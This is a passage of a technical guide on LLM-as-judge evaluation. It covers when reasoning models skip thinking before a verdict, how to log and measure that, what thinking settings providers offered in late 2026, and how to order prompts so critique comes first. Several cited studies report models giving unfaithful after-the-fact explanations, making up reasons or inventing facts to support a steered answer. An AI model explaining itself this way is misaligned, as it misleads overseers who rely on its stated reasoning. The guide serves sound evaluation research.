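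*ThinkPilot* (Li, Lin and colleagues, October 2025) automates the search for such openings. A language model proposes candidates like "Ok, let's think concisely", the program tests them on a task, and the next round builds on the best ones. Each opening is meant to trigger a type of behaviour, such as planning or flagging uncertainty. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, openings for planning succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with roughly 50–70% for handling uncertainty. Three other models decided by majority vote whether the behaviour had appeared, and they agreed only moderately.

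The choice of opening also affected results. On an instruction-following test, QwQ-32B scored 35.6% without an added opening. Openings aimed at behaviours suitable for the task raised this to 47.5%, while those aimed at unsuitable behaviours lowered it to 30.6%. Li and colleagues did not test judges, but an opening such as "I will first check each step" might help a critic.

NoThink is a method meant to make a model skip its thinking. It shortened responses by 84% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, where accuracy fell by 16 points, and by 72% on Qwen3-8B, where accuracy fell by 21 points. On QwQ-32B it shortened responses by only 4%, and on the hardest problems, from the AIME competition, responses got longer. Perhaps QwQ-32B moved its reasoning elsewhere in the response. So a method that produces near-direct answers from one reasoning model may barely affect another.

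### How far thinking follows instructions

Writing the opening of a thinking block is different from telling a model how to think. Several studies have found that reasoning models often don't follow instructions about their thinking, so "output only" is less likely to stop them from reasoning.

Marjanović and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to solve AIME problems within a token budget stated in the prompt. It often used far more tokens than requested, and they concluded that it can't regulate the length of its thoughts. They then tried training a model to respect a budget on an arithmetic puzzle. Rewarding the model for staying under a maximum produced very short, unhelpful responses. Rewarding it for staying close to the target taught it to keep to its budget, but it was less accurate than a model trained without a length reward.

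Telling a model to skip reasoning can also fail. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which models kept thinking after being told to "answer directly", or set aside a correct answer they had been given and started thinking again.

Wording still has some effect on length. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) combined phrases from "don't think" to "ultrathink" with budgets of up to 4,096 tokens. All the models wrote more when asked for more, but the correlation between requested and actual length was modest. For runs without extended reasoning, the researchers switched thinking off or inserted an empty thinking block rather than rely on the phrase "don't think". *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists that covers models as recent as Opus 4.6, reports more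 consistent results from telling a model to "think hard" than from letting it decide, but this evidence is anecdotal and doesn't come from a controlled test.

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) directly compared how often models follow rules in their thinking and in their visible replies. It gave six open-weight reasoning models 300 questions, each with a rule about language, length or format. In one condition the rule applied to the thinking block, and in the other to reasoning in the visible reply. The models followed the rule 15.6% of the time in the thinking block and 57.3% in the reply. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was told to reason in fewer than five words about 10 + 5, and it broke the rule in its first sentence by restating it.

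Some rules were much harder to follow than others. DeepSeek-R1 always thought in the requested language, but none of the six models ever thought in capital letters or in JSON, a structured data format. Telling a model that it had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by about 17 points on average, but every model still failed more than half the time. The rules concerned the form of the reasoning, so the results don't show how often a model would obey "check every step before deciding", which is closer to what these models already do.

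The newest work suggests that models can learn to follow such rules. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen et al., November 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on the same kinds of rule. An editing program finds the first place where the model's reasoning breaks the rule and replaces a few words, and the model continues from the corrected text. Training then focuses on the replacements, which average fewer than two tokens. The best version raised compliance from 13% to 97%.

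Compliance didn't fully carry over to types of rule absent from the training. On those, the original model complied 2% of the time, the version that had reached 97% complied 34% of the time, and a variant trained on a fixed set of corrections complied 68% of the time. This is a problem for anyone writing a judging prompt, because an instruction about how to examine a proof or a legal argument may well be of a type the model wasn't trained on.

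Qwen3-32B dates from 2025, and there are no comparable figures for the leading commercial models. Kwon and colleagues left out Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models because their interfaces did not return the reasoning text. Newer models with adaptive modes may use the prompt to determine whether to produce a thinking block at all. If so, a prompt that looks like a short-answer task could suppress that block as well as the visible critique. That would be more serious than any effect measured so far in reasoning models, and there seems to be no published test of it.

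## How to detect skipped reasoning and measure its effect on the score

None of the experiments described so far reports a direct-verdict rate. The closest published figure comes from *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, October 2026), which tested five small open-weight judges with a prompt that ended "Answer with exactly one character" and measured how often they opened with a verdict. The three judges with a thinking mode had it turned off, so a reply that opened with the verdict was a direct verdict.

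How often a model opened with its verdict depended heavily on details of the test, even the labels on the two answers. On the technical questions of JudgeBench, Qwen3-8B opened with its verdict on 51% of pairs when the answers were labeled X and Y, and on 68% when they were labeled 1 and 2. On LLMBar, a benchmark of short instruction-following comparisons, it did so on every pair. Llama-3.1-8B opened with its verdict on 99.8% of JudgeBench pairs, although another team had reported 9.5% for that model with a multiple-choice prompt. An evaluator therefore can't take the rate from someone else's paper or guess it from the wording of the prompt.

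### What to log

| Record for each item | How to get it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | The provider's usage record, or a count of the thinking block | Little or no thinking |
| Length of the visible critique | Count the tokens before the first verdict | A bare verdict, or one with the explanation after it |
| Share of steps mentioned | Search the critique for step numbers | A critique that covers only part of the solution |
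| Position of the verdict | Find the first and last verdicts in the raw reply | A verdict that changed along the way |
| Stop status | The API's status field | A reply that ran out of tokens |

An item counts as a direct verdict if the first two numbers are both below a threshold. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but computing the rate with two, such as 50 and 200 tokens, shows how much the choice matters.

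The share of steps a critic mentions should be calculated out of the steps it had to check. These are all the steps if the critic returns −1, or the steps up to and including the one it names if it stops at the first error. Even a full score is weak evidence that the critic checked the steps, because it can mention every step by writing "correct" after each number.

It is best to store the raw reply, because the parsed fields alone don't show whether the explanation came before the verdict. The raw text also shows when a judge changes its verdict partway through. Villuri and colleagues compared the first token with the final verdict for four of their judges, on pairs where the judge had opened with a verdict. The two differed in up to 5.5% of cases, typically because the judge opened with X, then argued for Y and chose it.

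Some evaluation software forces judges to give a verdict before writing any reasoning, by allowing only a verdict label as the first token. On 924 pairs of answers, the Qwen3 judges would have started with something other than a label in at least one of the two answer orders. When forced to start with a label, they picked whichever answer was shown first, in both orders, on 827 of those pairs. This bias was hard to see from overall accuracy alone, which changed by less than a point in seven of ten test conditions because the judges were close to chance on these pairs even when they could write at length.

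### Invalid outputs and reading by hand

Invalid outputs need to be counted separately from skipped reasoning, because a reply that hits the token limit halfway through a critique has no verdict even though the judge did reason. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's replies had no readable verdict because they were cut off at the 4,096-token limit. The share fell to roughly zero with a fixed output format that still put the explanation first. In a more extreme case from *SLMJury* (2026), models that always think used their entire 10-token limit on reasoning and never reached a verdict.

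The counts can't distinguish a real check from filler, so someone should read a random sample of both flagged and unflagged replies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) has a useful coding scheme with four categories:

- Verification: the judge does its own work, such as tracing through the code.
- Shortcut: the judge repeats someone else's claim, or gives a verdict of a few words and shows nothing.
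- Frame inheritance: the judge checks the work against the solver's own interpretation of the problem and never goes back to the problem statement.
- Rationalisation: the judge constructs a plausible argument for a wrong verdict.

Frame inheritance appeared in 85–100% of the critiques that wrongly endorsed an answer. It is easy to miss because a critique that has it can still be long and careful.

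A critique that looks thorough may still have contributed little to the verdict, so reading it is a limited test. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) took mathematical reasoning from small Qwen3 models and regenerated the rest of each response 50 times from every step to measure how much each step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one response, two sentences expressed almost the same doubt about an earlier mistake. The first had no effect on that chance, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text did much worse than was achievable, though human readers might do better.

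### When the provider hides the thinking

An evaluator who can't see the text of a model's reasoning can still usually find out whether the model reasoned and roughly how much. With OpenAI's models, the reported count of reasoning tokens is enough. OpenAI also marks a response as "incomplete" if it reaches the token limit, which can happen before any visible text appears.

With Claude, the log should record whether the response contains a thinking block, because the recorded length of the thinking text is zero both when the model skipped thinking and when the text is hidden. Anthropic bills for the full thinking even when the text is hidden, so the billed output tokens minus the tokens in the visible reply give an estimate of the length of the thinking.

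The same subtraction can work when software between the evaluator and the model omits the reasoning-token count. A post on Google's developer forum, *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, shows a usage record with 15 prompt tokens, 18 reply tokens and a total of 175. The other 142 tokens are presumably reasoning.

A token count doesn't show what the judge reasoned about. The judge may have spent 3,000 tokens checking the solution, or it may have ignored the solution and solved the problem from scratch. Summaries of the reasoning help a little, but they may omit steps the judge took, and a different model writes Claude's summaries. Asking the judge to include its hidden reasoning in the reply isn't a reliable alternative, because Anthropic warns that several recent models may refuse such requests, which would add invalid outputs.

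### The direct-verdict rate and the score

Let s be the direct-verdict rate, a the accuracy on the items with a direct verdict, and b the accuracy on the items where the judge reasoned. Leaving out invalid outputs, the score is

score = s·a + (1 − s)·b

To measure what the missing reasoning cost, rerun only the skipped items with a prompt that requires a critique, and call the new accuracy a′. If the other items do not change, the gain is

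gain = s·(a′ − a)

Here is an invented example with 1,000 items, where s = 0.30, a = 0.60, b = 0.80 and a′ = 0.75.

| | Items | Correct at first | Correct after the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdicts | 300 | 180 (60%) | 225 (75%) |
| Reasoned verdicts | 700 | 560 (80%) | 560 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 740 (74.0%) | 785 (78.5%) |

The gain is 0.30 × 0.15, or 4.5 points. Since a′ can't exceed 1, the gain is at most s·(1 − a), which is 12 points here. This limit helps in deciding whether to pay for a rerun. If only 1% of the verdicts are direct, fixing them can't raise the score by more than one point.

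The net gain of 45 items could be the result of many changes in both directions. For example, the rerun might have corrected 75 wrong verdicts and made 30 right ones wrong. The standard error of the net change would then be √(105 − 45²/300), or about 10 items, so a 95% interval for the gain would run from roughly 2.6 to 6.4 points. Some of those verdicts might have changed even without a new prompt, because sampling is random. Rerunning the same 300 items with the old prompt shows how many.

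The rerun has to be checked for direct verdicts too. If the judge still skips its critique on 60 of the 300 items, a′ measures the effect of asking for a critique, which may be smaller than the effect of writing one.

The assumption that the other items do not change holds only if the evaluator keeps their original verdicts. If the new prompt replaces the old one for every item, b may change as well, and the gain becomes

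gain = s·(a′ − a) + (1 − s)·(b′ − b)

If b fell from 0.80 to 0.76 in the example, the reasoned items would lose 2.8 points and the net gain would be only 1.7. Such a drop is realistic, since the critics in the DeepCritic paper located fewer errors and passed more correct solutions than with the original ProcessBench prompt. It is worth testing the new prompt on a random sample of the reasoned items before adopting it.

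ProcessBench F1 isn't an average over items, so the evaluator has to apply the formula separately to the flawed and the correct solutions, then combine the two new accuracies into an F1.

Comparing a with b directly, without the rerun, can give badly wrong answers because the judge doesn't skip items at random. Claude may skip thinking on requests it treats as simple, and OpenAI says its models use fewer reasoning tokens on simpler tasks. If a judge skips the items it finds easy, a can be higher than b even though reasoning helps. In another invented case, a judge scores 90% on the skipped items and 70% on the rest, so reasoning seems to lower the score by 20 points. Rerunning the skipped items with reasoning gives 95%, so reasoning raises the score on those items by five points.

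Villuri and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their judges tended to keep writing on pairs where their accuracy was near chance, however the researchers read the verdict. Someone who compared accuracy on those pairs with accuracy on the direct verdicts might conclude that writing makes judges worse.

### Can written reasoning change the answer?

The rerun measures the average effect of requiring a critique, but in any single reply the critique may only justify a verdict the model would have given anyway. Most tests of this used question-answering tasks.

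In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the thinking blocks of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models. Each of the 50 questions asked for a list of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the models' answers almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein. The inserted text gave a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were absurd (hatred of humans) and others sounded plausible (propagandists have misused Einstein's name).

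Across 45,000 responses, the expected item appeared more than 99% of the time without the insertion and between 7% and 44% of the time with it, depending on the model and the type of reason. So text in the thinking block can change the answer. But the insertion included an explicit decision, such as "NO Einstein", and the questions had no single right answer. A critique that describes a doubtful step in a proof is a much weaker influence on the answer.

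When asked why the item was missing, the models cited the inserted reason in only 1% to 18% of cases if it was absurd, and in 14% to 71% if it was plausible. They usually made up another explanation. A judge's explanation after the fact is therefore poor evidence of how it reached its verdict.

### Answers the model has before it reasons

Another approach is to check what the model would have answered without reasoning. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) closed the thinking block after one sentence about not thinking further and made the model answer at once. They collected 64 such guesses per question and took the most common. The table gives the accuracy of that guess, then the accuracy after normal reasoning.

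| Model | Counting letters in a word | Logic questions (KnowLogic) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% → 99.2% | 29.4% → 54.0% | 3.3% → 76.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% → 92.6% | 29.7% → 51.6% | 0.0% → 73.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17.3% → 73.3% | 24.9% → 27.2% | 0.0% → 63.3% |

The first guess on the mathematics problems was almost always wrong, so the reasoning can't have merely justified it. But the guess still influenced the reasoning, since responses were 21% to 43% longer when the guess was further from the final answer. In a separate test on the 14-billion-parameter model, Dang and colleagues deleted the question as soon as the model reached its first reasoned answer. This removed 31% to 53% of the remaining text and barely changed accuracy. They think the model keeps rechecking a sound result because it conflicts with the guess.

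*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracked the model's answer during reasoning by cutting off the thinking after each sentence and forcing an answer. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. For a judge, it would be a large effect if a third of verdicts depended on the reasoning, although the paper's title emphasizes the other 68%.

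The share seems to depend on difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the models' internal activations. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, early predictions were close to chance and improved as the reasoning went on. By analogy, a critique of a difficult proof is more likely to affect the verdict than a critique of a simple factual answer.

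An early answer can also shape the reasoning that follows. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) decoded a model's final answer from its activations before any reasoning, then altered those activations. The model changed its answer and in some cases invented facts to support the new one.

### Tests on judges

Agreement between a critique and its verdict is weak evidence that the critique determined the verdict. In the study of medical and scientific answers described earlier, Zhang and colleagues had another model check whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, agreement was higher when the verdict came first, even though the critique could not have influenced it in that order.

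Judges also write critiques that support wrong verdicts. Annotators for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, read the explanations that judges had given for wrong verdicts. The annotators could tell which wrong verdict the judge had reached from 87% of the explanations, and only 2% pointed to the correct verdict. A judge can also support a right verdict with a bad critique. *Judging the Justification* (2026) prints two critiques that favor the better of two answers. One identifies the worse answer's conversion error, while the other describes that answer's result as correct and favors the better answer mainly for its presentation.

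The most direct test is to change something irrelevant and check whether the verdict changes. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) ran this test in *Faithful or Fabricated?* on five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The judges compared pairs of summaries, mostly paraphrases with the same content, each labeled as written by a language model or an older program. They saw the swapped labels first and then the true ones.

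| Prompt | Verdicts that changed when the judge saw the true labels |
|---|---|
| Verdict, then a brief explanation | 76–85% |
| A list of criteria to consider | 76–82% |
| Evidence first, in separate turns | 5–22% |

In the evidence-first version, the judge wrote notes with quotations but no verdict, then gave scores based only on those notes, and finally ranked the summaries. The comparison is weaker support for putting critique first than it appears, because the evidence-first judges called 82–94% of equivalent pairs a tie when they saw no labels, and a tie leaves no preference to reverse. The paper also reports no confidence intervals.

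Tapwal and colleagues describe the prompt in the middle row as requiring notes and scores before the verdict, but the template they print puts the verdict field above the explanation. If they used it as printed, the judges were probably still giving direct verdicts, which would explain why the list of criteria made so little difference.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied verdicts read straight from the model's output probabilities, with no critique. On the part of LLMBar where the worse answer looks better, 50 judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time. A probe trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of features such as length. So a judge's activations may contain information pointing to the right verdict even when its direct verdict is wrong. The study didn't test whether a written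 critique would help the judge use that information.

They also edited the activations of 41 judges, and found that these edits could change the verdict starting a little over halfway through the network. But they say this doesn't prove that a judge normally uses the information the probe finds. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) has the same limitation. Its probes predict which verdicts will change when the two answers swap places, but they don't show why.

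Extra checking can correct a wrong verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that can gather evidence as they work, and showed them a suggested verdict. The suggestion overturned some correct verdicts but also corrected some wrong ones. In about a third of those corrections, the judge ran a decisive check that it had skipped before and based its new verdict on the result.

An evaluator can test a judge in a similar way without seeing its thinking. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) starts with a cue that a judge might rely on instead of looking for the error, such as the position of the last step that contains reasoning. The evaluator takes the items where the judge named the step the cue points to, moves the cue without moving the error, and runs the judge again. The evaluator then measures the share of these items on which the judge names the step the cue now points to.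 If the share is close to 1, the judge is following the cue, however good its critiques look. Even if the share is low, the judge's accuracy may have fallen, so the evaluator should also count how often it still names the step with the error.

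## Making sure the thinking mode is on

A high direct-verdict rate can come from the model's settings rather than the judging prompt. Thinking mode may be off, or the effort setting may be so low that short questions get no thinking. Rewriting the prompt might then add a visible critique, but it wouldn't fix the main cause. Checking the settings takes a few minutes, so it makes sense to do that first.

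### How a model starts thinking

Before a chat model receives a message, a script called the chat template converts the conversation into one string of text. It adds markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and it can write the first few characters of the model's turn. The chat template comes with the model, unlike the prompt template, which the evaluator writes.

Those first characters can turn thinking on or off. If the template writes the opening think tag, the model continues from inside a thinking block. If the template writes both tags with nothing between them, the thinking already appears to be over, so the model normally goes straight to its reply.

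Hybrid models have a switch that lets the user turn thinking on or off. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, a documentation page for software that runs open-weight models, lists the switch as `enable_thinking` for Qwen3 and `thinking` for DeepSeek-V3. An evaluator who reuses a Qwen configuration for DeepSeek may therefore set a variable that has no effect.

Some models have no such switch. Tinfoil, a hosting company, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 as models that always reason, and notes that GLM-5.3 ignores `enable_thinking`. Users can only adjust the effort level, a setting such as "low" or "high" that influences how much the model thinks. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes these levels as "relative allowances for thinking rather than strict token guarantees". For Claude, Anthropic writes the effort level into the prompt, so it works more like an instruction than a budget.

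Most current commercial models also vary how much they think from one request to the next, even at the same effort level. Two items in the same judging run can therefore get very different amounts of reasoning, and one can get none.

### DeepSeek-R1's empty thinking blocks

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of a reasoning model that sometimes skipped its reasoning. DeepSeek's *Update README.md* reports that R1-series models "tend to bypass thinking pattern" on certain queries, leaving only two line breaks between the opening and closing think tags. It warns that this could hurt performance and recommends forcing every output to begin with the opening think tag and a line break. A mirrored copy of the change dates from 1 February 2025, less than two weeks after R1's release.

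The developers didn't say which queries produced empty blocks, how often this happened, or how scores compared with and without the remedy. In the same README, they had already advised users to add "Please reason step by step" to mathematics prompts. Perhaps that instruction didn't always prevent empty blocks, or perhaps they appeared mostly on other kinds of query.

Token order explains why the remedy should work. Once the tag is in place, the model can't start with the visible reply. Reasoning presumably follows in most training examples that open a thinking block, so the model is likely to reason here too.

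The single line break may matter too. Many models have a separate token for two line breaks in a row. If R1's empty blocks usually consisted of the opening tag, that token and the closing tag, then forcing a single line break starts the model on a different sequence. DeepSeek doesn't offer this explanation, and it would need testing.

Starting the response with the opening thinking tag makes an empty thinking block less likely, but the model can still write the closing tag next. If it did so for 1% of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, about 34 thinking blocks would be empty. The opening tag also doesn't guarantee that the thinking will be long enough or that it will address the solution being judged.

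This remedy can also make the logs misleading. bsvaz, a user on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that two R1 models wrote a closing think tag but no opening one, probably because the chat template had already put the opening tag in the input. Another Hugging Face thread describes a similar problem with vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models. After someone added the opening tag to the template, vLLM returned an empty reasoning field even though the model had reasoned. An evaluator who relied on that field would conclude that the model had skipped thinking on every item. With this setup, it is safer to find the closing tag in the raw output and count the tokens before it.

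Users of commercial models often can't apply the remedy because it requires control over the start of the reply. For Claude 4.6 and later models, Anthropic rejects any request that supplies the opening of the reply. Earlier Claude models accept such requests only when thinking is off.

### Settings in late 2026

The table summarizes the main model families. For DeepSeek and Qwen, it lists the defaults of Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models. Other hosts may use different defaults.

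| Models | Default | Can a call have no thinking? | What the evaluator can log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 and later | On, with high effort on most models and medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at any effort level | Count of thinking tokens |
| GPT-5.6 | Medium effort | Yes, at effort "none" | Count of reasoning tokens |
| GPT-6 series | Medium effort on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models reject "none" | Count of reasoning tokens |
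| Gemini 3 series | High on 3.1 Pro, medium on 3.5 to 3.8 Flash, minimal on 3.5 Flash-Lite | Likely at "minimal", which some models reject | Count of thought tokens |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | On, with high effort | Yes, if the user disables thinking | The reasoning text |
| Qwen3.6 Plus, Qwen3.5 9B | On | Yes, if the user disables thinking | The reasoning text, in Qwen3's tagged format |

Leaving the thinking setting at its default is risky because the default differs between model versions. On Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, thinking is off unless the request turns it on, but on Opus 5 it is on by default. An evaluator who runs the same code on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 without specifying the setting would be comparing a judge that doesn't think with one that does.

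OpenAI has lowered its default reasoning effort and then raised it again. According to Microsoft's developer reference page *ReasoningEffort type*, all models before GPT-5.1 default to medium effort, but GPT-5.1 defaults to "none". Anyone who upgraded a judge to GPT-5.1 without setting the effort would have turned its reasoning off. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 default to medium again. In its migration guide for GPT-5.6, OpenAI advises developers to set the effort intentionally.

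*What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* notes that Google lowered the default thinking level from high to medium with that model. The cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite defaults to "minimal", which Google describes as matching the "no thinking" setting for most queries, though the model may still reason a little on complex tasks. Evaluators judging thousands of items are likely to consider a cheap model like this one, and with the default setting they may get mostly direct verdicts. Gemini 4 Carbon, which became generally available on November 10, 2026, also has a thinking level. According to Real Python's *Gemini 4 Carbon Explained*, it thinks for longer than its sibling model, Argon.

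Turning thinking off doesn't always remove the reasoning. Google Cloud warns that when the thinking budget is zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite return no thought content but may still write "reasoning-style text" in the reply.

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 reject requests to turn thinking off, but they can still skip it on some calls because they use the adaptive mode. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Steering thinking* stated that Claude "always thinks" at maximum effort and "almost always" does at high effort. By October, the page said that no effort level guarantees a thinking block on every request. It is unclear whether the models' behavior changed or only the description.

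Temperature can also matter, and evaluators often lower it to make a judge's verdicts more repeatable. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Together AI passes on DeepSeek's recommendation of temperature 1.0 and warns that lower values can "collapse the reasoning trace" and make answers worse. Together AI gives no figures, but evaluators could easily check this by running a few dozen items at 1.0 and at a lower temperature. Newer Claude models reject any temperature other than the default.

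### How the request affects automatic allocation

Anthropic confirms that the wording of a request affects whether Claude thinks. Adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message encourages Claude to think, and "Answer directly without deliberating" discourages it. The second phrase doesn't reliably work on Haiku 5.5. Anthropic also warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording and recommends measuring how often thinking blocks appear with and without a phrase.

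Anthropic gives no rates, and its examples don't involve judging. Still, "Output only the number of the first wrong step" is fairly close to "Answer directly", so it could reduce thinking on Claude. An evaluator who needs a short reply could add the wording Anthropic suggests to encourage thinking: "This task involves multistep reasoning. Think carefully before responding."

Models that match their reasoning to the complexity of the task could think too little when judging, because a judging task can look much simpler than it is. OpenAI lists classification among the common uses for reasoning effort "none". Google gives "Is this email asking for a meeting or just providing information?" as an example of a classification task that doesn't need thinking. A prompt that asks whether a proof is correct has the same form, but answering it may take pages of work. Both companies' advice is for users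 choosing a setting, so it doesn't show how the models themselves allocate their thinking.

According to Anthropic, Claude tends to think less per request as a conversation grows. In a run of tool calls, Claude usually does most of its reasoning right after new user input, and it can skip reasoning on later requests that only process tool results, even at maximum effort. A judge that grades 50 solutions in one conversation may therefore think less about the later ones. Starting a new conversation for each solution avoids this and keeps earlier verdicts from influencing later ones.

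### Output formats and software that change the setting

Evaluators often want verdicts in a structured format that a program can read reliably. They can get this by forcing the judge to call a tool whose fields hold the verdict. According to Anthropic, when a Claude model accepts forced tool calls, its response starts with the call and contains no thinking block. If the tool has only a verdict field, the judge will give every verdict without reasoning, whatever the effort level. The newest models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, reject forced tool calls. Anthropic recommends letting the model choose the tool and saying in the prompt when to use it, so the model can think first.

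Changing the thinking setting between a tool call and its result also causes a problem in multi-step judging, because Anthropic's API then disables thinking for that request without returning an error.

Some hosts can also turn thinking off when a request specifies a JSON format. According to *Reasoning for chat completions*, io.net does this unless the request explicitly enables reasoning, because thinking combined with a JSON format can produce invalid JSON. An evaluator who switched to JSON to get fewer invalid outputs could therefore lower the judge's accuracy without noticing.

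Software between the evaluator and the model may also change the effort level:

| Software or host | What the evaluator requests | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | "None" on GPT-5.5 or later | The model reasons at its default effort |
| Vercel's shared effort setting | "Minimal" or "medium" on Gemini 3 models | Vercel requests "high" |
| Together AI | "Low" or "medium" on DeepSeek V4 Pro | The model runs at "high" |
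| io.net | A level the model doesn't offer | The closest level it does offer |

The first row concerns Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI notes that for OpenAI models, Inspect handles "none" by leaving the reasoning setting out of the request. Someone who uses Inspect to compare a judge with and without reasoning may get reasoning in both runs and conclude that it makes no difference. Vercel, which routes requests to many providers, offers a separate setting for Gemini's native levels. The changes in the middle two rows raise the effort, so they are unlikely to cause verdicts without reasoning, but they would make a comparison of low and high effort meaningless.

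Token counts can show that something has gone wrong, but a missing count doesn't necessarily mean zero. In *Gemini-3.1-pro-preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the thought-token count appeared at medium and high thinking levels but not at low. In *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, another user found that an outdated software library didn't report thinking tokens, although Google was billing for them. That user had also set the thinking budget to zero, with no effect.

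### Reported cases of too little thinking

Apart from DeepSeek-R1's empty blocks, few cases are documented of automatic allocation giving a task too little reasoning. Knowledge Space's *Claude Adaptive Thinking & Effort Control* reports that lowering Claude's default effort in March 2026 caused a measurable regression across thousands of sessions. This is weak evidence because the page is an anonymous set of notes. A lower default is also a different problem from skipping thinking on particular requests, although the result may look the same to a user who never set the effort.

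No one appears to have published the share of judging items on which a current Claude, GPT or Gemini model skips thinking. Madur's average of 33 reasoning tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from moral scenarios, so it doesn't show how often the model skips thinking when judging.

Users have also reported the opposite problem. *thinkingLevel*, another post on Google's forum, describes a 42-token prompt, sent at the low level, that used 63,853 thought tokens and produced no answer. Over two days, 36 calls used between 60,000 and 65,000 thought tokens each, and several also returned nothing. In a judging run, the calls with no answer would be invalid outputs. The low level evidently didn't cap thinking, so a separate token limit is still useful. It needs to be generous, because thinking and the visible reply share it. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens when first trying its reasoning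 models.

### Checklist for a judging run

1. Look up the default for the exact model version and host, then set thinking and effort explicitly anyway.
2. Avoid forced tool calls. If the host requires a JSON format, enable reasoning in the same request.
3. Start a new conversation for each item, and use the temperature the developer recommends.
4. Run about 30 items first, including some that look easy, and check the reasoning-token count for each one. If the counts are zero or missing, look at the raw response before changing the prompt.
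5. Run the same items at a different effort level. If the token counts barely change, the setting may not be reaching the model.
6. Record the settings with the score. An invented example is "GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI API, effort set to high, limit 25,000 tokens, median 1,900 reasoning tokens, none on 4 of 1,000 items, run on December 1, 2026".

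## Writing the prompt so that critique comes first

Even with the right settings, wording still matters for models that have no thinking mode and for models that can skip it. Many current prompts leave no room for a critique. The English, Chinese and Japanese templates in *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), a study of numerical scoring, allow only one number, with no explanation. A scoring template in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes two instructions to reply with only the score. Requesting only a score can be a sensible way to save tokens with a reasoning model, which can examine the work in its thinking block, but other models will give a verdict without a critique.

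Much of the evidence on alternatives comes from models that were solving problems, so it applies to judges only by analogy.

### A separate instruction to write the critique

Some prompts call for reasoning but don't require it in the reply. The judge template in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) includes the line "Before judging, please analyze step by step." A reasoning model could do this analysis in its thinking block and then reply with only its choice.

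Making the critique part of the required output is safer. Khalifa and colleagues' main judging prompt has a line for the critique of each step and asks for the yes-or-no verdict "after your analysis". A reply with only a verdict would break that format, but would have satisfied the original ProcessBench prompt. The evaluator also gets a visible critique to log and read.

Asking for a written check of each step can use extra tokens, because a reasoning model may do the work in its thinking block and then write it all out again. A model can also write "this step is correct" on every line without really checking.

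Other parts of the prompt can undo the instruction to critique first. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a reasoning template that works well on its own but does worse inside long production prompts that tell the model to put its conclusion first. An evaluator who adds a critique instruction should therefore check the whole prompt, including the system prompt, for lines such as "lead with the answer" or "be brief".

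### The critique before the verdict

In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) changed only the output instruction of a judging prompt. Four GPT models rated 25 sets of dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), ten times with each version of the prompt. The table shows the average scores of three of the models when they had to reply in JSON, which has named fields.

| Requested output | GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | GPT-4 (0613) | GPT-4 (1106) |
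|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 4.03 | 3.13 | 6.74 |
| Score, then reasons | 4.66 | 3.26 | 7.69 |
| Reasons, then score | 5.78 | 5.34 | 7.54 |

For the older GPT-4, adding reasons after the score hardly changed it, but putting similar reasons first raised it by about two points, as the token-order explanation predicts. The newer GPT-4, however, gave almost the same score in either order.

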